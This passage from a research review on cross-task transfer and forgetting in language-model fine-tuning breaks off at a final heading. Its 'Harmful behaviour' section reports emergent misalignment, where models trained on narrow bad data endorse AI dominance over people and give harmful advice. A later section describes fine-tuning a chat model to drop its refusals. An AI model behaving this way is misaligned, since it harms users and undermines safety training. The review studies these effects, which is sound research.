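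The losses also depend on the starting model. Mathematics training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's performance outside mathematics by 1.8 points, but the same training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Huan and colleagues' RL model, which improved on every benchmark, started from a pretrained model and could gain partly by learning to answer in a readable form. Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned to reason from another model's solutions, so it may have had less room to improve in this way.

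### Supervised fine-tuning

Krishna, Naik and colleagues built a larger matrix with SFT in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025). They trained LoRA adapters for the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets of 10,000 examples each. Four of the datasets cover sentiment or toxicity: product reviews from Flipkart and Amazon, film reviews from IMDB, and toxic text from a collection called the Pile. PAWS asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. MetaMath contains math word problems (tested with a similar set, GSM8K), Goat contains plain arithmetic, and Magicoder contains programming tasks.

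The table gives the original model's accuracy in percent, then each adapter's change in percentage points. Results on the training task are in bold. Each dataset has about 2,000 test questions, so changes of less than about 3 points could be noise.

| Trained on | GSM8K | Goat | Magicoder | PAWS | MNLI | Pile | Flipkart | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (accuracy)* | 9.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 46.3 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 51.5 |
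| MetaMath | **+35.2** | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.8 | +3.8 | −17.5 | −10.2 | −1.8 |
| Goat | +3.6 | **+18.3** | +0.1 | −1.8 | +1.4 | +8.7 | −5.7 | −6.4 | +1.6 |
| Magicoder | +9.4 | +2.1 | **+7.8** | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.4 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| PAWS | −1.2 | +1.4 | −0.8 | **+23.8** | −0.6 | +10.6 | −51.5 | −10.0 | −4.7 |
| MNLI | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +11.4 | **+49.7** | +12.7 | −57.7 | +5.9 | +2.1 |
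| Pile | +2.9 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +10.1 | −0.1 | **+46.8** | +20.4 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Flipkart | +4.8 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +9.3 | +2.5 | +10.7 | **+29.1** | +6.9 | +25.7 |
| Amazon | +3.2 | +2.8 | +0.9 | +9.2 | +4.6 | +9.5 | −23.6 | **+29.5** | +17.6 |
| IMDB | +3.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +9.1 | +1.0 | +7.9 | +22.0 | −0.4 | **+40.0** |

Similarity of topic did not predict which scores rose or fell. Amazon and Flipkart both contain product reviews, but training on Amazon lowered the Flipkart score by 23.6 points, while training on film reviews raised it by 22.0 points and training on toxic text raised it by 20.4. Models did better on word problems after training on programming than after training on arithmetic. Even training on Flipkart reviews raised the score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 4.8 points.

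Krishna and colleagues also compared the datasets using automatic measures of style and meaning, but these predicted transfer no better. MNLI was very similar to MetaMath but did not transfer to GSM8K, while Flipkart did transfer, despite being very different from MetaMath in style.

Transfer between many pairs of tasks is also asymmetric. Training on programming improved performance on word problems, but training on word problems did not improve programming. Training on Flipkart raised the Amazon score by 6.9 points, while training on Amazon lowered the Flipkart score.

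The largest changes probably reflect which labels the models tended to output more than what they understood. About 81% of Flipkart reviews in the dataset are positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral. After training on MNLI, the model scored 5.9% on Flipkart, about what it would get by always answering "neutral". After training on PAWS, it scored 12.1%, close to what it would get by always answering "negative". The gains are also weak evidence of better understanding, since the adapters trained on IMDB and on toxic text scored 85.6% and 83.9%, only a little above the 81% they would get by always answering "positive".

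Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of label shares by raising the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 20% to 50%. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The topic and task were the same, so the change in label mix alone removed most of the transfer. They also report that balancing improved toxicity detection, but the evidence is unclear because they give the original adapter's score as 39.1% in one place and 49.1% in another. The balanced adapter scored 50.1%.

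They attribute the mathematics results mainly to output length. Magicoder's long answers are closer in length to worked solutions of word problems than Goat's short ones are. Models trained to generate text carried over some of the training data's length, usually producing answers between their old length and that of the training data. The explanation is plausible because longer answers leave room for intermediate steps. However, Goat and Magicoder also differ in content, so comparing them can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

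Krishna and colleagues attribute the gains from training on review datasets to greater sensitivity to grammar, because these models improved most on word problems with certain grammatical structures. Answer length can't explain the gains, since training on classification mostly left it unchanged. They also found that the models were less likely to stop too early, which could raise scores without any better grasp of language.

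To look for broader abilities behind the matrix, Krishna and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of tests whose scores rise and fall together across models. They included the original model and a smaller one given worked examples, for 11 models in all. The first four components covered about 75% of the variation in scores:

| Component | Tests that weigh most | Name given |
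|---|---|---|
| 1 | GSM8K, Goat, Magicoder, Flipkart | reasoning |
| 2 | PAWS, Pile, Flipkart, Amazon, IMDB | sentiment |
| 3 | GSM8K, Magicoder, MNLI, Amazon, IMDB | general language understanding |
| 4 | Goat, Magicoder, Amazon, as opposed to GSM8K | arithmetic with large numbers |

Krishna and colleagues named the four components after seeing how the tests grouped, and some tests fit their labels badly, such as Flipkart under reasoning. The components cover 75% of the variation in scores, but with only 11 models and ten tests, four components would typically cover about 80% even if the scores were purely random. They are a convenient summary of this matrix, but weak evidence that the model has four underlying abilities.

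Fine-tuning on one task can have little effect on others. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) fine-tuned 25 models on four tasks in materials science. Two tasks involved predicting a number, either a compound's band gap (an electronic property) or its dielectric constant. The other two involved identifying a crystal type or filling in a missing entry in a database of materials facts. Most changes on tasks outside the training data were no larger than the normal variation between repeated runs of the original model.

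The clearest transfer was between the two numerical tasks. GPT-4.1's typical error on dielectric constants fell from 16 to 7.9 after training on band gaps, though the best models trained directly on dielectric constants had errors below 2. Training on the numerical tasks did little for the other two tasks, and vice versa. All four tasks share a topic, so the form of the answer predicted transfer better than topic did.

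The small losses offer limited reassurance because the original models' scores had little room to fall. These models correctly answered only 2% to 6% of the database questions and 13% to 39% of the questions about seven crystal types. Venugopal and colleagues also didn't test abilities outside materials science. By contrast, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, and found that training on one generally lowered performance on the other.

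### From office work to software engineering

Agents are models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. They first used SFT to train it on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then used RL, with a reward equal to the share of a task's grading criteria that the agent met.

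None of the training tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents must fix problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its score also rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out office tasks, and by 9.6 and 3.5 points on two other tests of tool use.

The gain on software tasks is too large to attribute to chance. Ritchie and colleagues compared the original and trained models on 731 software tasks and report that the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed. The overall scores imply that it also failed about 35 that the original had solved. McNemar's test gives a $\chi^2$ of about 15. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 10,000 tests.

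Changes in how the model worked may explain the result. After training, it ran formal tests in 73.3% of software tasks, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. It also reread less material. In one task, both the original and trained models found existing helper functions that did what was needed, but only the trained model used them. Ritchie and colleagues argue that long office tasks taught the model to choose sensible intermediate goals, keep track of what it had learned, follow earlier requirements and check its work.

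The experiment can't confirm that explanation because it covers one model and one training run, with no comparison run on software tasks or on short office tasks. Another possibility is that the model picked up general working habits from Kimi K2.6 during the SFT stage and the office setting mattered little. Even so, the result is a clear case of transfer that a forecast based on topic similarity would have missed.

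### Harmful behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves towards its users. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Models fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed extremist politics and AI dominance over people.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where such behaviour spreads. They built 12 narrow datasets of prompts paired with harmful answers, one for each combination of three subject domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four types of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). For each of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they fine-tuned a separate copy on each dataset and tested every copy on all 12 combinations. Another language model judged whether each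 answer was both harmful and coherent.

Harmful behaviour spread more readily across subject domains than across types of task. A model trained to give bad medical tutoring, for example, would tend to give bad tutoring in finance and sports too. But harmful behaviour did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user directly what to do.

The type of task in the training data also affected how many answers were harmful overall. After training on tutoring, 62.7% of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's answers across all 12 combinations were harmful, compared with 24.2% after training on summarisation. When the results were grouped by subject domain instead, the averages ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

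Part of the difference between tasks comes from the prompts. A request for financial advice leaves more room for a harmful but sensible-sounding answer than a request to summarise a passage. When a language model rated in advance how much room each prompt left for such an answer, prompts with higher ratings led to more harmful answers.

In a related experiment, an exception to this pattern, harm spread more to another task in the same domain than to the same task in another domain. Askin and colleagues trained a model to match the token probabilities of one that had learned to give harmful medical tutoring. The new model gave harmful answers to 74.8% of requests for medical advice but only 45.2% of requests for tutoring in finance.

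Askin and colleagues ran a cleaner test using an artificial language in which each task had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They trained a small model to give the misaligned answer to one task in one domain. Its use of misaligned answers rose by 84 to 93 points on the same task in all five domains, including one that shared almost nothing with the training domain. On the other five tasks, the rise ranged from about zero to 78 points. The task with almost no rise required counting, as the training task did, so even in an artificial language it can be hard to predict which other tasks the training will affect.

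Fine-tuning can make a model give more harmful answers even when the training data contains none. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on math solutions written by misaligned copies of the same model. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 25.6% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original.

Ye and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects. They produced 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 examples, that changed one of eight behaviours in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers, and automated judges rated it as natural as real post-training data. The model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

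Most of these effects weren't specific to that model. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets increased the behaviour in all five. Among datasets whose effects three language models had all failed to predict, 53% did. The changes were often modest, though, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The search selected datasets for their side effects, so its results can't be used to estimate how often such effects occur in everyday training data.

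### Regularities and exceptions

The most consistent pattern is that transfer depends on which domain is used for training and which for testing. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training on knowledge improved performance in mathematics, but training on mathematics reduced performance on knowledge. In Krishna and colleagues' matrix, training on film reviews improved performance on Flipkart reviews, while training on Amazon reviews reduced it. A similarity score that is the same in both directions can't forecast such results on its own, whether it measures topic, style or reasoning steps.

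What the model has to do in a task often predicts gains and losses better than the task's subject does. This holds for numerical answers in materials science and for harmful tutoring across subjects, and it may hold for agents on long tasks. The evidence is weaker in RL, where the closest equivalent is Hu and colleagues' comparison of reasoning steps.

Mathematics gains from an unusually wide range of training data. Cheng and colleagues found that it improved after RL on other domains, Hu and colleagues found that it improved after knowledge training, and Krishna and colleagues found that it improved after six of the eight other kinds of SFT. Models may learn a lot of mathematics in pretraining that they don't use reliably until later training changes how they answer. If so, gains in mathematics are weak evidence of whether a run will help in other domains.

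Other patterns differ between experiments. In Krishna and colleagues' SFT matrix, training on programming helped mathematics but not the reverse, whereas in Hu and colleagues' controlled RL runs, transfer was stronger from mathematics to programming. Performance on tasks unrelated to the training data generally fell in the study of 24 task pairs, barely changed in the materials science work and often improved in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

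Mixing domains doesn't reliably prevent losses either, even in domains included in the training data. Cheng and colleagues' mixed run matched or beat their single-domain runs, though it used six times as much data. But when Hu and colleagues trained on a mixture, their model gained 1.9 points in code and lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 in knowledge.

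## How far the model's outputs move, and whether that predicts forgetting

Benchmarks reveal forgetting only in the domains someone thought to test. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed a measure that needs no tests of old abilities. They claim that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs have moved on the new task alone:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

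Here $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability distribution over answers, and $\pi$ is the trained model's. If a model fine-tuned on chemistry still answers chemistry questions much as it did before, only more accurately, it should program about as well as before. If its chemistry answers have changed a lot, it should have lost ability on other tasks, regardless of the training method.

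### The evidence for the claim

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires writing correct calls to software. They trained dozens of copies with different settings. The SFT copies learned from correct answers by other models (DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry). The RL copies used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks of general ability, including common sense, instruction following and programming.

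At the best settings for each method, RL improved accuracy on the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, which were worst after training on mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry.

Training a language model hundreds of times is expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test called ParityMNIST. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so "0" and "8" are both correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a clothing recognition task. They then trained it on digits alone and measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit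 "1", while another used two labels for each parity.

Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against $D$, regardless of the method or the labels. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Other candidates, such as the size of the weight changes, predicted forgetting less accurately. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy.

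A close fit could still arise because aggressive training both moves the outputs and damages old abilities. Two further experiments changed the training labels while keeping SFT as the method. In the first, for each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the original network's own. SFT on labels from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than RL. In the second, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. These experiments are good evidence that the answers a model learns matter more than the algorithm, but both used the digit network, where the oracle is easy to compute.

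### Why RL tends to reach nearby solutions

Suppose a prompt has two equally correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3.

In ten samples, RL sees about six As, one B and three wrong answers. Rewarding only the correct ones gives the model a new target in which A and B keep their old ratio of six to one. That target is the closest error-free distribution to the model's current one. To see why, let $S$ be the set of correct answers. Any distribution $q$ that uses only answers in $S$ satisfies

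$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \ln \pi(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ keeps the model's own proportions. A training step moves the model toward this target. The model then samples again, and the same reasoning applies from its new position.

SFT's target depends on who wrote the answers. If the dataset always uses B, the model has to abandon A, even though A was already correct. The table compares four possible end points, all of which answer correctly 99% of the time:

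| Trained model | A | B | Wrong | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old ratio | 0.849 | 0.141 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Almost always A | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Even split | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Almost always B | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 3.25 |

A real RL run may not keep the old ratio exactly. The model samples A more often than B, so RL also reinforces A more often, and the model may drift toward giving A almost every time. Even then, its outputs move much less than they would under SFT on a dataset of Bs.

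Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of RL, with rewards of 1 and 0, converges to the error-free model with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. They acknowledge that the proof relies on a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack. Their forgetting law also uses the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$. The two directions rank the models in the table identically, but they can disagree, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ grows without limit when a model stops giving an answer it used to give.

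RL also differs from SFT in penalizing wrong answers, so experiments on the chemistry task separated the effect of that penalty from the effect of sampling. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, gave results much like GRPO's. A method that contrasted right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like SFT. The difference between RL and SFT therefore came from whether the answers were sampled from the model itself.

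None of this explains why changing a model's chemistry answers should damage its programming, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes one for a simple linear classifier. Even when every training label is correct, SFT also teaches the classifier an arbitrary preference among correct labels. Fitting that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong labels, which makes earlier predictions worse.

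Experiments on language models are consistent with this. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less damage to general abilities when SFT skips tokens where the model confidently predicted a different continuation. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from skipping tokens to which the model gave low probability. In the example, those are the tokens that would turn an A into a B.

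### A second account of on-policy data

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but explain it differently. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). After SFT on MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks, whereas it lost nothing after GRPO.

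Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that doesn't use GRPO's relative advantages, also forgot much less than models trained with SFT. The REINFORCE result counts against the explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), which attributes RL's lower forgetting to the way it weights samples.

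The result is surprising because SFT might seem the safer way to preserve old behaviour. SFT's objective penalises a model for missing any kind of answer in the data, while RL's lets it settle on one good kind and drop the rest. Chen and colleagues simulated both objectives with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and RL lost slightly more overlap with the old peak than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64).

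A model with two curves behaved differently. SFT drew probability away from the old curve to cover the new peak, which reduced the overlap by 0.12. RL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first nearly unchanged. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for mixtures like this one: RL's effect on the old peak becomes exponentially small as the peaks move apart. But in the simulation, the RL-trained model also began to forget when the new peak was far from anything it already produced. The simulation is only a loose analogy for a language model, because a language model uses the same weights for old and new tasks.

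Chen and colleagues also checked the KL law on their two smallest models. Each cell below gives $D$, followed by the average loss on other tasks in points:

| Model | Trained on | SFT, own answers | SFT, another model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
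| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every row. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the larger KL went with the larger loss in only two of six rows. The Pearson correlation across all 18 entries is 0.52 ($R^2 = 0.27$ for a straight line). The correlation is weak partly because it pools tasks with very different KL scales, and taking the logarithm of KL raises it to about 0.62. Pooling can't explain the reversals within a row, though some are small enough to be noise, since each KL estimate used only 100 examples.

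The column for SFT on the model's own answers is also hard to reconcile with the on-policy explanation. Chen and colleagues generated those answers with the original model and kept only the correct ones. In the two-answer example, this dataset would have the old ratio of As to Bs, which is the nearest possible target. Yet the Llama model lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU this way, and its KL was almost ten times as high as GRPO's. Evidently, a model trained toward a nearby target doesn't always stop there. But when Chen and colleagues had the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

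### The effect of the learning rate

A run that overshoots a nearby target may be taking steps that are too large. Chen and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times lower for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the models learned less of the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. But Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that smaller learning rates greatly reduced the loss of general capabilities, though not always to zero, while performance on the target task stayed comparable.

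*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) then repeated some of the SFT experiments that had shown severe forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' MMLU experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT with different settings matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches made the score 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on the old ones.

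Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer and learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that is given the correct one. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old tasks. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on old tasks, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar-exam questions, SDFT was clearly better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, so on-policy training kept some advantage even after careful tuning.

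Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared four 1-billion-parameter models at equal training loss and found that higher learning rates caused more forgetting. They suggest that larger steps change the model's representations more for the same improvement in training loss. Within a single step, the shift in representations grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly.

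A lower learning rate isn't always safer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through the data at two learning rates. Its instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at $5\times10^{-5}$, and to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$, where the model also learned less mathematics. A second pass at the lower rate made up most of the mathematics shortfall but recovered almost none of the instruction following. Huan and colleagues used the same base model, so a lower learning rate might not have prevented the declines they found after SFT.

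The learning-rate results are compatible with the KL law, since SFT at a low learning rate may forget less because it moves the outputs less. Joshi and colleagues don't report KL, so their runs can't test this explanation. Their results do contradict the stronger claim that a model has to train on its own samples to keep its old abilities. The SFT runs on language models in *RL's Razor* may have used learning rates too high to show that SFT can preserve those abilities, since all were at least $10^{-5}$.

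In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news-style documents containing invented facts. At $10^{-5}$, the highest of the five learning rates they tried, the model's mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%. A lower rate kept it at 45.2%, and the score on the new facts was only 4.6 points lower than at $10^{-5}$.

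### What a single number leaves out

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested the KL law directly. For two models and two sets of documents, they correlated KL on the training domain with how much the models got worse at instruction following and mathematics. On the news documents, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. These results neither confirm nor refute the law, because each correlation rests on only about six trained models, too few to distinguish any of these values from zero. The biomedical training also caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict.

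There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting, but the limit uses KL on the old task:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}.$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL per token on old prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, an average KL of 0.0001 limits the change to 10 points. An average of 0.01 limits it to 100 points, which is the full range and so rules nothing out. KL on the new task can substitute for $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law, only for models with equal success on the new task, and builds a further argument on it.

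Even if the law held perfectly, $D$ would give one number for all domains, so it could not predict how the change differs between them. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' run at the highest learning rate, the model lost 25.4 points in mathematics, 14.9 in instruction following and 9.2 in programming. Its score on a broad set of reasoning tasks fell by only 1.4 points, and its score on a test of reasoning about stories rose by 0.9.

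The abilities that the original post-training had improved most were also the ones that later declined most. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-trained score, so any error in that score raises or lowers both.

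One number may be enough to choose between settings on a given dataset. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs, most old abilities rose and fell together as the settings changed. On each of their three training tasks, three benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as all nine benchmarks.

$D$ also depends on the trained model, so nobody can calculate it before training. A developer could track it during a run and stop when it passed a limit, but the right limit varies widely. In Chen and colleagues' table, the Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 on Countdown without forgetting anything, while the Qwen model lost 14.0 points after MMLU training with a KL of 3.0. To set a useful limit, the developer would need earlier runs on the same task and tests of the abilities those runs damaged.

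## Whether a lost ability is erased or only suppressed

When a model's score in a subject falls, training may have erased the ability from the weights, or only suppressed it, so that the weights still hold it but the outputs no longer show it. Developers can't distinguish these cases using benchmark scores or the KL divergence between old and new outputs. They can easily restore a suppressed ability, but they have to teach an erased one again. If safety training only suppresses a harmful ability, later fine-tuning may also bring it back.

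Researchers test for suppression by probing the model's representations, changing the prompt, or retraining the model briefly to see how fast the ability returns.

### Probing the representations

A network can fail a task without having lost any information about it. If training only reordered the numbers in its last representation, an output layer fitted to the old order would give useless answers. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used a test that is unaffected by such changes. They froze a network after it had learned a new task and trained a fresh linear classifier, called a probe, on its representations of data from the old task. They compared this probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained in the same way before the network learned the new task.

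In one experiment, an image network learned half the classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from 85% to 64%, while the probe's fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In a longer sequence of ten tasks, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe still scored 64.8%.

A high probe score doesn't prove that the network kept what the old task taught it, because a probe can also do well on a network that never learned the task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore divided each loss by the earlier gain:

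$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{r_{\text{after task}} - r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{after task}} - r_{\text{before task}}}.$$

Suppose learning a task raises output accuracy from 20% to 80% and probe accuracy from 60% to 80%, and later training lowers them to 26% and 62%. Output accuracy fell by 54 points and probe accuracy by only 18, but each lost 90% of its earlier gain.

Hess and colleagues found much the same in a sequence of 19 image tasks. For all but the first few tasks, the network's representations lost nearly all they had gained from training on the task, as did its outputs. They also trained a second network on the same sequence without the task being tested. By the end, a probe could perform that task almost equally well using either network's representations, so whatever ability seemed to survive could have come from training on the other tasks.

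*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found that pretrained image networks lost almost nothing that a probe could detect. But the paper measured absolute losses, and pretraining may already have supplied most of the features the probe used.

Low probe accuracy is ambiguous too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to detect it.

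### Changing the prompt

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) attributes forgetting to a change in the task a model infers from its prompt. After fine-tuning on code, a model might treat an ordinary question as a programming request. If this explanation is right, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should bring the old ability back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

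*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) supports the same account with measurements of function vectors, which are internal activations that represent a task. It concludes that fine-tuning mostly changes which task an input activates and leaves the old task functions in place.

A prompt that restores a lost ability is strong evidence that the ability was only suppressed, because the weights haven't changed, provided the prompt doesn't teach the ability through hints or worked examples. The original model needs to be tested with the same prompt, since a better prompt could raise a fine-tuned model's score without reversing anything that fine-tuning did. Models often fail to recall facts they hold, even without any forgetting. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimated that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro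 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first.

An ability may remain in a model even when no prompt can bring it out. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied training meant to remove chosen data from a model. In some models, general performance collapsed and neither new prompts nor worked examples restored it, but brief retraining did.

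### Retraining briefly

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a retraining test that could not reteach the answers. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

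To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model saved at different points in the run. They trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end scored 96%. The retraining questions didn't include the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept almost all of those facts.

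Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it obey every request. Its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%, then rose to about 99% after training on ten refusals. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, since ten examples might be enough to teach refusal from scratch. Training a model with no earlier safety training on the same ten refusals would have helped test this.

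Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) included such a control in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing twists. The control model had never seen twists in pretraining. Two of the fine-tuned models still put twists in 12% of their stories, as often as the control did. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56% and 44% in the fine-tuned models, against 31% in the control. By 3,000 steps, the shares were 75% and 81%, against 81% in the control, so only the early speed of relearning was informative.

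*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) used a stricter control. It compared associations that a model had once learned with associations that had received the same exposure but had never been learned. The model relearned the first group faster than it learned the second, with most of the advantage in the first few steps.

### Two timescales in an artificial grammar

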